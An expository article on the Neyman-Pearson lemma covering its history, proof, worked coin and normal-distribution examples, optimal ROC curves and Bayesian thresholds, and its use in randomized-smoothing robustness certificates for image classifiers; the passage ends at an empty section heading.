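# The Neyman-Pearson Lemma: Optimal Tests Between Two Hypotheses and Robustness Certificates for Classifiers

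## Background: hypothesis tests, their errors, and robust classifiers

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, is a theorem of mathematical statistics about choosing between two rival explanations of some data. Among all rules that wrongly reject the first explanation no more than a chosen share of the time, it identifies the one that most often detects the second explanation when it is true. Nikulin's encyclopedia entry, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, notes that statisticians often call it the fundamental lemma of their subject. Machine-learning researchers have since used the lemma to prove that an image classifier will keep its answer when someone tampers slightly with the picture.

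### Tests and their two errors

A drawer holds two coins that look alike. One is fair, and the other lands heads 80 percent of the time. Someone takes out a coin, tosses it ten times and has to decide from the number of heads which coin it is.

A statistical hypothesis is a claim about the probabilities behind the data. Here the null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is the biased one. A test is a rule, fixed before seeing the data, for choosing between them. Both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each one specifies the probability of every possible outcome. "The coin favours heads" would be a composite hypothesis because it allows several distributions, such as a 51 percent or a 99 percent chance of heads. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (1992) uses nearly the same example, in which the hypothesis that the chance of heads equals one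 half is simple and the hypothesis that it is above one half is composite. Most questions in practice involve composite hypotheses, but the lemma itself deals with one simple hypothesis against another.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability, fair coin | Probability, biased coin | Biased divided by fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.7% | 110 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 26.8% | 27 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 30.2% | 6.9 |
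| 7 | 11.7% | 20.1% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 20.5% | 8.8% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 24.6% | 2.6% | 0.11 |

Suppose the rule is to declare the coin biased on eight heads or more. A fair coin produces that many heads 5.5 percent of the time, and the tester then chooses the alternative although the null is true. This is a false alarm, or error of the first kind, and its probability is the size of the test. The biased coin produces fewer than eight heads 32.2 percent of the time, and the tester then fails to detect the bias, which is an error of the second kind. The remaining 67.8 percent is the power of the test, the probability of choosing the alternative when it is true.

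A stricter tester could require at least nine heads, which lowers the size to 1.1 percent but also lowers the power to 37.6 percent. The balance between the two is a matter of judgment rather than mathematics, and Neyman and Pearson (1933) left it to the investigator in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They compared it to Laplace's old problem of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one depends, they wrote, on things like the punishment and the danger to the community.

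The last column of the table holds the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. Eight heads are 6.9 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and each further head multiplies the ratio by four. For data on a continuous scale, such as weights, any single exact value has probability zero, so the ratio compares probability densities instead. (Neyman and Pearson put the null first in their comparison. This turns the inequality around and changes nothing else.)

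If the size must be at most 5 percent, the eight-heads rule slightly exceeds the limit, while the nine-heads rule stays far below it and gives up 30 points of power. A tester can reach a size of exactly 5 percent by using the nine-heads rule and also declaring the coin biased with probability 0.893 when exactly eight heads come up. The power is then 64.6 percent. A test function describes such a rule by assigning to each possible outcome the probability of choosing the alternative on seeing it. Here the function equals 1 for nine or ten heads, 0.893 for eight and 0 for fewer. Lecture notes from Wichita State University define size and power as the average values of this function under the null and under the alternative. Few scientists would let chance decide the conclusion of an experiment, and the 1933 paper works with yes-or-no regions of outcomes, but a test function can reach any size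 exactly.

### From one hypothesis to two

Before Neyman and Pearson, the leading approach to testing specified only the null hypothesis. Ronald Fisher's 1925 book *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* had spread it through the sciences. The researcher computes the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null were true, and treats a small probability as grounds for doubting the null. The choice of test statistic determines which results count as extreme. The statistician Erich Lehmann points out in his 1993 article *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses* that Fisher did not ask why a researcher should use his test statistics rather than others.

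A fair coin is exactly as likely to give two heads or fewer as eight heads or more. A rule that rejects the fair coin after eight or more heads therefore has the same size, 5.5 percent, as one that rejects it after two or fewer, and the fair coin alone gives no reason to prefer either rule. But the eight-heads rule detects the biased coin about two times in three, while the two-heads rule detects it less than once in 10,000.

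People make subtler versions of the mistake in the coin example. Neyman and Pearson considered five measurements from a bell-shaped distribution with a known mean and an unknown spread. The alternative is that the spread is twice what the null specifies, and the test allows a 1 percent false alarm rate. A test based on the ordinary sample variance, which measures deviations from the sample's own average, misses the alternative 49 percent of the time. Measuring deviations from the known mean instead reduces the misses to 42 percent. Neyman and Pearson thought researchers had probably often used the worse test.

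Fisher did not accept that this needed a theory. In passages that Lehmann quotes, he argued that an experimenter who knows the material already knows which discrepancy is of interest and picks a test to suit it. That may well describe good laboratory practice, but it does not help much when two experienced people pick different statistics for the same question, which is roughly the situation that troubled Pearson.

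In 1926 Egon Pearson, who worked in his father Karl Pearson's department in London, began to doubt the reasoning behind the tests then in use. He wrote about his doubts to W. S. Gosset, who published as Student. Bartlett, in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference*, traces the idea of considering alternative hypotheses to Gosset's letter to Pearson of 11 May 1926. Lehmann (1994) reports in *Jerzy Neyman* that Gosset suggested people are inclined to reject a hypothesis that makes the sample very improbable if some other hypothesis would make it reasonably probable. That autumn Pearson took his doubts to Neyman, a Polish mathematician who had spent the previous year in London. Neyman later admitted that his reply had not been very helpful, because he had not yet noticed that there was a problem.

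Neyman and Pearson worked mostly by post, between London and Warsaw. Their two-part paper in 1928 set out the two kinds of error and the distinction between simple and composite hypotheses, and it proposed the likelihood ratio as a general basis for tests. This satisfied Pearson, but Neyman thought the likelihood ratio was somewhat arbitrary, because they had no argument that it should give sensible tests, only cases they had tried in which it did.

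Neyman found a way to state the question so that it had an answer while he was alone one evening in the statistical laboratory of the agricultural university in Warsaw. *Topicality of the scientific achievements of Jerzy Spława-Neyman (1894–1981)* (Krzyśko, 2024) reproduces his account. His wife and some friends had come to take him to the cinema, and the idea came to him as he went to the window to answer them. He realised that, for any given rule and any given alternative, the probability of a miss has a definite value that one can calculate. The best rule therefore minimises this probability while keeping the probability of a false alarm at its fixed value. He recognised this as a problem in the calculus of variations, and probably a simple one.

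According to Lehmann's memoir, Neyman wrote to Egon Pearson in February 1930 that he had found "a rigorous argument in favour of the likelihood method", and a month later he had the general solution for testing one simple hypothesis against another. The result appeared in print three years later. Error Statistics' *Neyman-Pearson Tests* (2024) recounts that Karl Pearson presented the paper to the Royal Society despite being sceptical of its contents, and that Fisher refereed it favourably before becoming one of the theory's harshest critics. The paper did not yet use the word "power", which Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced in their next paper, later in 1933, according to Lehmann's *The Neyman-Pearson Theory* (2011).

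### Classifiers, small alterations and certificates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Modern image classifiers are accurate on ordinary pictures but surprisingly easy to fool. If a neural network classifies a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually make it misclassify the photograph with a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change adversarial because someone searched for it deliberately. Random changes of the same size rarely cause a misclassification.

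The size of an alteration is commonly measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale with pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. An alteration of length 1.0 in the paper's units could change one pixel by the full 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

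The obvious defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. This helps, but it is hard to know how much, because even if every known attack fails against a classifier, a better one may still succeed. This had happened repeatedly by 2019, and Cohen and colleagues list several papers in which stronger attacks broke defences that had looked sound.

A robustness certificate is meant to end that contest. It is a proof that the classifier's answer at a given input stays the same for every alteration in a stated set, including alterations nobody has thought of. The set is often a ball around the input, and the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball the proof covers. A certificate does not establish that the answer is right, so a classifier that mistakes a cat for a truck can have a valid certificate for "truck".

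Most early certificates came from analysing the network itself, layer by layer or with mathematical optimisation, which became impractical as networks grew. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, methods that determine exactly whether an answer is safe had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Methods that needed less computation handled somewhat larger networks, but they sometimes failed to certify safe answers and did not scale to ImageNet either, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

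Smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing model, called the base classifier, without examining its internals. Given a photograph, the smoothed classifier returns the answer that the base classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to every pixel. In practice, this answer is estimated by running the base classifier on many copies of the photograph, each with fresh noise, and taking the most frequent result. The clean probability, written p_A, is the probability that the base classifier gives this top class on a noisy copy of the unaltered photograph. If the base classifier labels 95 percent of all possible noisy copies of a cat photograph as "cat", p_A is 0.95.

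Lecuyer and colleagues had already used such a vote as a provable defence, and Cohen and colleagues tightened the guarantee with an argument like the one behind the lemma. Intuitively, because the noise is much larger than the alteration, the alteration hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around the photograph, so it cannot change the vote by much either.

This protection reduces accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise objects through the noise. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of unaltered pictures at the lightest noise level they list and on 44 percent at the heaviest, which was four times as strong. The heavier noise allowed certificates against larger alterations.

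Such a vote has the same mathematical form as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that a noisy picture came from the original photograph, and the alternative is that it came from the altered one. The base classifier serves as the test, and any answer other than "cat" counts as choosing the alternative. The size of this test is the probability that a noisy copy of the original gets an answer other than "cat", which is 5 percent when p_A is 0.95. Its power is the same probability for the altered photograph. The lemma limits the power of every test of a given size, even one that wasn't built to tell the two photographs apart, so it limits how often the base classifier can answer something other than "cat" for noisy copies of the altered photograph. If that limit is below one half, "cat" still wins the vote.

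## What the lemma states and why it is true

The lemma gives the most powerful test for a given cap on the false-alarm rate. The test ranks the possible outcomes by likelihood ratio and chooses the alternative for the highest-ranked ones until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap.

### Buying power with false alarms

Suppose an experiment has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability under the null | Probability under the alternative | Likelihood ratio |
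|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 |

Choosing the alternative on D adds 0.05 to the size of the test and 0.40 to its power. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, compare the tester to a buyer on a limited budget who ranks goods by value per dollar. The cap on the size corresponds to the budget, an outcome's probability under the null to its price, and its probability under the alternative to its value. The likelihood ratio therefore corresponds to value per dollar.

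At a significance level of 0.05, the rejection region contains only D and the test has a power of 0.40. Raising the level to 0.20 adds C to the region and brings the power to 0.70, and raising it to 0.50 adds B and brings the power to 0.90.

Now suppose the false-positive rate can be at most 0.10. Choosing the alternative on D uses 0.05 of this, which leaves too little to always choose it on C, since C has probability 0.15 under the null. But the tester can choose the alternative one time in three when C comes up. This adds 0.05 to the false-positive rate and 0.10 to the power, bringing the power to 0.50. Without randomising, the tester can only reach 0.40, because D is the only outcome with probability 0.10 or less under the null.

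Ties in the ratio limit the sizes that a cutoff alone can give. The ratio is exactly 2 every time C occurs, so a rule with only a cutoff has to reject on all occurrences of C or none of them, and its size jumps from 0.05 to 0.20. To get a size in between, the tester needs a randomised test, like the two-coin test that left the decision on eight heads partly to chance.

The loss from refusing to randomize can be much larger than 0.10. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, gives an example with three outcomes, whose probabilities are 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 under the null and 0.008, 0.002 and 0.99 under the alternative. The last outcome is strong evidence for the alternative, but a test that always rejects the null after it has a size of at least 0.15. If the size is capped at 0.05, a test that doesn't randomize can reject only after the middle outcome, which gives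 it a power of 0.002. This test is absurd, since it rejects the null after an outcome that is 25 times as probable under the null as under the alternative. Rejecting the null at random on a third of the occurrences of the last outcome has the same size and a power of 0.33.

Lehmann and Romano note that researchers usually avoid the problem by picking a cap that whole outcomes can meet exactly, such as 0.05 or 0.20 in the four-outcome example. *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post on the economics of the lemma, dismisses the cases where randomising helps as "boring, merely-technical complications". That is fair enough for someone analysing an experiment, but the theorem would be much messier without partial purchases. A buyer who must take whole items may do better by skipping a good one that doesn't fit, and Lehmann and Romano point out that the best selection then has no explicit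 formula. (Computer scientists know the two shopping problems as the fractional and the 0-1 knapsack problem.)

The blog post also explains why the ranking uses the ratio of the two probabilities and not their difference. Suppose a common outcome has probability 0.20 under the null and 0.40 under the alternative, while a rare one has probabilities 0.01 and 0.15. The test may reject a true null with probability at most 0.20. Ranking by difference puts the common outcome first, and rejecting whenever it occurs uses up the full 0.20 and gives a power of 0.40. Ranking by ratio puts the rare outcome first, which uses only 0.01. The remaining 0.19 allows the test to reject 95 percent of the time when the common outcome occurs, so the power is 0.15 plus 0.38, or 0.53.

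The post explains why the lemma is true with a marginal argument. Adding a small region around an outcome to the test raises the power by the region's probability under the alternative, but uses up false-alarm budget equal to its probability under the null. The region is worth adding when its likelihood ratio, the power it adds per unit of budget, exceeds the marginal rate, which is the power that a unit of budget would add elsewhere. In the four-outcome example with a budget of 0.10, the test includes only part of C, so the marginal rate is 2. Raising the budget to 0.11 would raise the power from 0.50 to 0.52.

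### The statement

An outcome x has probability f₀(x) under the null and f₁(x) under the alternative. A test function φ has size Σ φ(x) f₀(x) and power Σ φ(x) f₁(x), where the sums run over all outcomes. For continuous data, f₀ and f₁ are densities and the sums become integrals. The size is capped at α, which is strictly between 0 and 1. Lehmann and Romano state the lemma in three parts.

1. *Existence.* There is a threshold k and a test φ∗ of size exactly α, with φ∗(x) = 1 wherever f₁(x) > k f₀(x) and φ∗(x) = 0 wherever f₁(x) < k f₀(x).
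2. *Optimality.* Any test of this form is most powerful, meaning that no test of size at most α has greater power.
3. *Uniqueness.* Any other most powerful test agrees with φ∗ except where f₁(x) = k f₀(x), apart from outcomes that have probability zero under both hypotheses. It also has size exactly α, unless some test of size below α already has power 1.

Neyman and Pearson's main achievement was proving optimality. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, noted that existence and uniqueness were still open for the general version of the lemma, which allows several constraints at once, and settled both. Textbooks still differ in how much of the lemma they include. Johnson (2016), in *Comparing Variations of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma*, collected the versions in ten textbooks, and at least one, by Bain and Engelhardt, states only optimality.

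### Why no test does better

The proof of optimality is short. Let φ be any competing test whose size is at most α, and consider this product for each outcome x:

(φ∗(x) − φ(x)) · (f₁(x) − k f₀(x))

**Step 1.** The product (φ∗(x) − φ(x))(f₁(x) − k f₀(x)) is never negative. Where f₁(x) > k f₀(x), φ∗(x) is 1 and φ(x) is at most 1, so neither factor is negative. Where f₁(x) < k f₀(x), φ∗(x) is 0 and φ(x) is at least 0, so neither factor is positive. Where f₁(x) = k f₀(x), the second factor is zero, so the product is zero whatever the values of φ∗(x) and φ(x).

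**Step 2.** Since every product is at least zero, so is their sum:

Σ (φ∗(x) − φ(x)) (f₁(x) − k f₀(x)) ≥ 0

**Step 3.** Multiplying out gives four sums, and each of them is the size or the power of one of the tests:

[power of φ∗ − power of φ] − k [size of φ∗ − size of φ] ≥ 0

**Step 4.** The size of φ∗ is α, so

power of φ∗ − power of φ ≥ k [α − size of φ]

**Step 5.** Because the threshold k is not negative and the size of φ is at most α, the right-hand side is at least zero, so φ∗ has at least as much power as φ.

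In the four-outcome example, the best test of size 0.10 always chooses the alternative on D and chooses it one time in three on C, with k = 2. A competing test that chooses the alternative one time in three on B and never on the other outcomes also has size 0.10.

| Outcome | φ∗ − φ | f₁ − 2f₀ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| B | −1/3 | −0.40 | 0.133 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

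The products add up to 0.433. This equals the difference in power between the best test (0.50) and the competitor (0.067), because the two tests have the same size and the term with k drops out.

The proof uses each assumption at a specific step. Step 1 relies on test functions taking values between 0 and 1 and on φ∗ following the ratio. Step 3 requires both hypotheses to be simple, because a composite hypothesis would give each test several sizes or several powers, and the sums would no longer reduce to single numbers. Step 4 uses the exact size of φ∗. If a ratio test has size 0.05, the proof shows that it is best among tests of size up to 0.05, but another test may beat it under a cap of 0.10. Only step 5 uses the cap on the competitor's size.

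The proof assumes nothing else about the competing test, which may ignore the likelihood ratio, make random choices, or be designed without knowledge of either hypothesis. The data can be a single number or a photograph with a million pixel values, and neither distribution has to be bell-shaped. The proof also allows zero probabilities, because it works with f₁ − k f₀ and never divides by f₀. An outcome that only the alternative can produce has an infinite likelihood ratio and adds nothing to the false positive rate, so φ∗ always rejects the null hypothesis when it occurs.

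The inequality in step 4 is slightly stronger than the lemma needs. If a competing test has size below α, its power is lower than the optimal test's by at least k times the difference in size. The inequality also holds for tests with size above α, whose power can exceed the optimal test's by at most k times the extra size. *Hypothesis Testing IV* (2010), a set of lecture notes, derives both optimality and uniqueness from this one inequality. In the four-outcome example, a test of size 0.20 can have at most 0.20 more power than the best test of size 0.10, because k is 2 and the extra size is 0.10. The test that always rejects on D and C reaches that limit.

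Neyman and Pearson argued with regions of outcomes instead of test functions. They used the calculus of variations to study small shifts in a region's boundary, and found that the likelihood ratio must be constant along the boundary of a best region. They then compared the region that the ratio selects with a rival region of the same size. Because the sizes are equal, removing the outcomes that both regions contain leaves two remainders with the same probability under the null. The ratio is at least k in the selected region and at most k outside it, so the selected region's remainder has at least as much probability under the alternative. This version is probably easier for many readers to remember, but the version with test functions also covers randomised tests without extra work.

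### Finding the threshold, and when the best test is unique

To find k, start with a very high threshold and lower it gradually. The probability that the ratio exceeds k when the null is true starts near zero and rises as k falls. It may reach α exactly at some k, and then a plain cutoff does the job. Otherwise it jumps past α at some k, which happens because the ratio equals that k with positive probability. The tester then chooses the alternative on ties with probability

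(α − P₀(ratio > k)) / P₀(ratio = k)

where P₀ stands for probability under the null. For the four outcomes at size 0.10 this is (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.15, or one third. The 0.893 for eight heads in the example of the two coins came from the same formula.

The uniqueness part follows from the product in the proof. Suppose φ is also most powerful, so its power equals that of φ∗. If k is positive, step 4 can hold only if the size of φ is α. The products then add up to zero. Because none of them is negative, each one is zero, so φ(x) = φ∗(x) wherever f₁(x) differs from k f₀(x).

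The two tests can differ at ties, provided ties add the same amount to each test's false positive rate. Suppose outcome C consists of two outcomes, a green light and a blue light, each with probability 0.075 under the null and 0.15 under the alternative. A tester with 0.05 of the allowed false positive rate left can choose the alternative on a third of all lights, or on two thirds of the green ones and none of the blue. Both tests have a power of 0.50.

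Neyman and Pearson had an example in which ties in the likelihood ratio make many different tests equally good. A measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of known width but unknown location. If the interval runs from 0 to 1 under the null and from 0.5 to 1.5 under the alternative, the ratio is 1 everywhere in the overlap. A best test of size 0.05 chooses the alternative for any measurement above 1, which is impossible under the null, and for measurements in any part of the overlap with total length 0.05. Its power is 0.55 whichever part the tester picks.

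The exception in the uniqueness part concerns k = 0. If the alternative never produced A in the four-outcome example, choosing the alternative on B, C and D would detect it every time, at a size of 0.50. With a cap of 0.60, also choosing the alternative on a fifth of the A's would use up the remaining 0.10 without adding any power, so tests of size 0.50 and 0.60 would both be most powerful.

### Two normal distributions

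Let the data be one number x from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Under the null its mean is 0 and under the alternative its mean is 1, which statisticians write as N(0,1) and N(1,1). The likelihood ratio is

f₁(x) / f₀(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2) = exp(x − 1/2)

The likelihood ratio increases with x, so ranking outcomes by the ratio is the same as ranking them by x, and the best test chooses the alternative when x exceeds some cutoff. Each single value of x has probability zero, so ties don't matter and the tester doesn't need to randomise.

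For a size of 0.05 the cutoff is 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff is about 3.1. Under the alternative, x is centred on 1 and has to exceed that mean by 0.645, which happens with probability 0.26. The best possible test at this size thus misses the alternative about three times in four, because one measurement is not much evidence when the two means are a single standard deviation apart.

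The general formula takes only a few more lines. Let the standard deviation be σ under both hypotheses, and let the alternative shift the mean from 0 to some positive number δ. The ratio is exp(δx/σ² − δ²/(2σ²)), which again increases with x. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645. A cutoff c gives size α when

1 − Φ(c/σ) = α, that is, c = −σ Φ⁻¹(α)

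The power is the probability of exceeding c when the mean is δ:

power = 1 − Φ((c − δ)/σ) = Φ((δ − c)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + δ/σ)

The last expression depends only on the size and the shift in standard deviations. At a size of 0.05, the power is 0.13 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.64 for two standard deviations and 0.91 for three. The power is one half when δ/σ equals −Φ⁻¹(α), which is 1.645 at this size. Dudley gives an easier case, with means 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the means are five standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between them has a size of 0.0062 and a power of 0.9938.

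Several measurements work the same way. Bell (2004), in *Session 10*, shows that for independent normal measurements with a common standard deviation, the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through their average. The average of n measurements has standard deviation σ/√n, so the shift in standard deviations grows with the square root of n. *Most powerful tests for two simple hypotheses*, another set of lecture notes, takes ten measurements from N(0,1) or N(1,1). The shift is then √10, or about 3.16 standard deviations, and the best test of size 0.05 misses the alternative only 6 percent of the time. (The notes print 0.087 for this, which seems to be a slip, because their own expression comes to 0.064.)

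*Hypothesis Testing IV* gives a more everyday example. A seafood shop sells unmarked packages of frozen shrimp, and each package contains either jumbo shrimp, at 12 to the pound, or large ones, at 16 to the pound. Only the jumbo are a bargain. Individual weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of an ounce, and the clerk will weigh four shrimp from the package. The null hypothesis is that the shrimp are large, so a false alarm means buying the wrong package. Four large shrimp weigh 4 ounces on average and four jumbo 5.33 ounces, a difference of about 2.67 standard deviations, since the total has a standard deviation of half an ounce. A customer who accepts a 5 percent chance of buying large shrimp by mistake should buy when the four weigh more than 4.82 ounces, and will then recognise a jumbo package 85 percent of the time. No other test based on the four weights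 can have a higher success rate with the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

### The curve of best power

The optimal receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the highest attainable power against the size, for every size from 0 to 1. Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, treat it as a measure of how hard the two hypotheses are to tell apart.

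For the four outcomes, the curve of power against size consists of straight segments joining (0, 0), (0.05, 0.40), (0.20, 0.70), (0.50, 0.90) and (1, 1), with size given first. The slopes of the segments are 8, 2, 0.67 and 0.2, which are the likelihood ratios of the outcomes in the order in which the tester adds them to the set where the test chooses the alternative. The tester always adds the remaining outcome with the highest ratio, so the slope never rises and the curve is concave. The points between the corners belong to randomised tests. Of the 16 tests that never randomise, only five lie on the curve, including the test that never chooses the alternative and the one that always does.

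Bell's second argument for concavity does not require listing outcomes. If we choose at random between any two tests on the curve before looking at the data, the size and power of the combined procedure are weighted averages of the two tests' sizes and powers, with the same weights. Every point on the straight line between the two tests is therefore attainable. The curve of best power cannot fall below any such line, so it is concave.

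For the normal example with a shift of one standard deviation, the curve of power against size is smooth, and its slope at each point is the threshold k of the test there. The slope is about 3.1 at a size of 0.05 and about 0.6 at a size of 0.50, so allowing more false alarms adds much more power when the size is small. Raising the size from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the power from 0.26 to 0.39, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only about 0.03.

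The curve lies above the diagonal on which power equals size unless the two distributions are identical. A tester can reach the diagonal by ignoring the data and choosing the alternative with probability α. Lehmann and Romano use the uniqueness part of the lemma to show that this test, φ(x) = α, is most powerful only if the distributions are identical. Its values are neither 0 nor 1, which a most powerful test allows only at ties, so every outcome must be a tie. Then f₁ is k times f₀ everywhere, and since both add up to 1, k must be 1.

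According to Hajek and Kang, a curve of best power is continuous and concave, never decreases, and ends at a power of 1. Conversely, every curve with these properties is the curve of best power for some pair of hypotheses. The curve may start above zero, because a test with no false alarms still has some power if the alternative can produce outcomes that the null rules out.

This gives a way to recognize a poor test without knowing the best one. Many practical detectors compute a score from the data and raise the alarm when the score is high. Each cutoff gives a size and a power, and together these points trace out a curve. It was already known that an optimal curve must be concave. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) proves the converse for curves made by moving a cutoff. The slope of such a curve at each cutoff is the likelihood ratio of the score there, so if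 the slope never rises as the cutoff is lowered, the detector ranks scores in order of their likelihood ratios. This makes it optimal among tests that use only the score, though the score may leave out useful information in the data. In the four-outcome example, a detector that ranks C above D goes from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.30) and then to (0.20, 0.70). The slope rises from 2 to 8, so this ranking is not optimal.

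Dents can also come from having too little data. Hajek and Kang note that a curve estimated from samples is a staircase and usually not concave, even if the test is optimal. Replacing the staircase with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it never makes the estimate worse by their measure of distance.

The lemma also gives the lowest power a test of a given size can have. Reversing every decision of a test with size α and power β gives a test with size 1 − α and power 1 − β. A test of size 0.90 on the four outcomes becomes one of size 0.10 when reversed, and the reversed test has a power of at most 0.50, so the original test has a power of at least 0.50. The test that chooses the alternative on A, B and two thirds of the C's has a power of exactly 0.50.

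## What "most powerful" promises and what it does not

The lemma by itself does not cover alternatives that allow many distributions, and it leaves the choice of size open. Statisticians have also disagreed since the 1930s about whether to optimise error rates when a scientist wants to know what a particular data set shows.

### When the alternative is a range of possibilities

Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 under the null and an unspecified positive mean under the alternative. Each positive mean is a simple alternative with its own most powerful test. A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test within the same cap on false alarms has greater power against any distribution that the alternative allows.

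Here such a test exists, because the 5 percent cutoff of 1.645 is the same for every positive mean. The best test against a mean of 1 is therefore also the best against 0.5 or 3. Likewise, in the ten coin tosses, the 5 percent test designed for the 80 percent coin is the best one against every coin that favours heads. The best test can still have low power. If the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the power is only 15 percent, and no other test of that size does better.

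The Karlin-Rubin theorem covers these cases together. Let a number θ index the possible distributions, and let T be a statistic computed from the data, such as the number of heads. The family has a monotone likelihood ratio in T if, for every pair θ₀ < θ₁, the ratio of the density under θ₁ to the density under θ₀ never falls as T rises. For such a family, the test that chooses the alternative when T exceeds a cutoff is uniformly most powerful for testing θ ≤ θ₀ against θ > θ₀. The cutoff, with randomisation when T equals it if necessary, must give a false-alarm rate of exactly α at θ₀. Because the null is also composite, the test's size is the highest false-alarm rate over all the distributions in the null.

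This follows from the lemma. For any θ₁ above θ₀, ranking outcomes by T agrees with ranking them by likelihood ratio, so the same test is most powerful for θ₀ against every such θ₁. Its probability of choosing the alternative never falls as θ rises, because a most powerful test has at least as much power as a test with the same false-alarm rate that ignores the data. Its false-alarm rate over the null is therefore highest at θ₀, where it equals α. Any other test whose false-alarm rate is at most α over the whole null also meets that limit at θ₀, so by the lemma it cannot have greater power at any θ₁ above θ₀.

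The requirement that the likelihood ratio be monotone excludes some distributions, including the Cauchy, which looks like a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. If a shift moves its centre from 0 to 1, the likelihood ratio peaks at 2.6 for a reading of 1.6 and then falls back towards 1, so a reading of 100 is almost no evidence either way. The best 5 percent test against a shift of 1 chooses the alternative for readings between about 1.4 and 1.9. Against a shift of 10, the best test does so between about 5.6 and 50. These regions don't overlap, so no test is uniformly most powerful, even though the problem is one-sided.

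For normal measurements, no single 5 percent test is most powerful against means on both sides of the null value. The test built against a mean of +1 has power 0.26 when the mean is +1. If the mean is really −1, a measurement has to land 2.645 standard deviations above the mean to exceed the cutoff, which happens with probability 0.004. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 percent of the time would give about twelve times as much power. The test built against −1 has power 0.26 at −1 and 0.004 at +1. By the uniqueness part of the lemma, a test that was most powerful against both means would have to agree with both of these tests, which is impossible because they reject for different measurements.

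The usual compromise rejects when the measurement is more than 1.96 from zero in either direction. Its power is 0.17 at both +1 and −1. If we average the two alternatives into one distribution, with probability one half on each mean, the likelihood ratio increases with distance from zero, so by the lemma this two-sided test has the greatest average power. But maximizing the average is a choice, and with unequal weights the best test would have cutoffs at different distances from zero. The many alterations an attacker could make to a photograph are also a composite alternative.

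### Choosing the false-alarm rate

A Bayesian tester also compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold, but derives the threshold from two other inputs instead of from a chosen size. One is the prior probability of each hypothesis, meaning its probability before the data come in, here π₀ for the null and π₁ for the alternative. The other is the cost of each error, c₀ for a false alarm and c₁ for a miss. The expected cost of a test is

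π₀ c₀ · size + π₁ c₁ · (1 − power) = π₁ c₁ + Σ φ(x) [π₀ c₀ f₀(x) − π₁ c₁ f₁(x)]

To make this as small as possible, set φ(x) to 1 wherever the bracket is negative and to 0 wherever it is positive. The tester therefore chooses the alternative when

f₁(x) / f₀(x) > π₀ c₀ / (π₁ c₁)

Every such rule is a most powerful test at its own size. The two approaches differ only in which point they use on the curve of best power.

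If the drawer holds one fair and one biased coin and the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1, and the tester should declare the coin biased on seven heads or more. This test has a size of 17 percent and a power of 88 percent. If the drawer holds nineteen fair coins and one biased coin, the threshold rises to 19, and the tester should require at least nine heads. Under the eight-heads rule, which has a size of 5.5 percent, about 60 percent of the coins declared biased from this second drawer would be fair. That percentage can be very different from the size, which is the share of fair coins that are declared biased.

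The approaches also diverge as data accumulate. Suppose we have a hundred measurements with standard deviation 1 and a mean of either 0 or 1. Their average then separates the hypotheses by ten standard deviations. The most powerful 5 percent test still puts its cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the null, where the data are about 370 trillion times as probable under the null as under the alternative. Rejecting the null there is absurd, but the test does so because it uses all of the 5 percent false alarms that the cap allows. A Bayesian who has equal priors and treats the two errors as equally bad would put the cutoff halfway, and the probability of either error would be less than one in a million. Any sensible follower of Neyman and Pearson would do the same, because they wanted the investigator to balance the two errors, a step that investigators skip when they use 5 percent for everything.

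The Bayesian rule needs a prior, and often nobody has a defensible one. Cox (1958) noted in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* that there is little dispute about using prior probabilities when a random procedure with known probabilities has picked the population. The drawer example meets that condition, but a new drug is not drawn at random from a set with a known share of useless ones. Lehmann writes that Fisher, Neyman and Pearson were all very hostile to the Bayesian formulation, and that their work was partly motivated by a wish to avoid priors.

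### Rules of behaviour or measures of evidence

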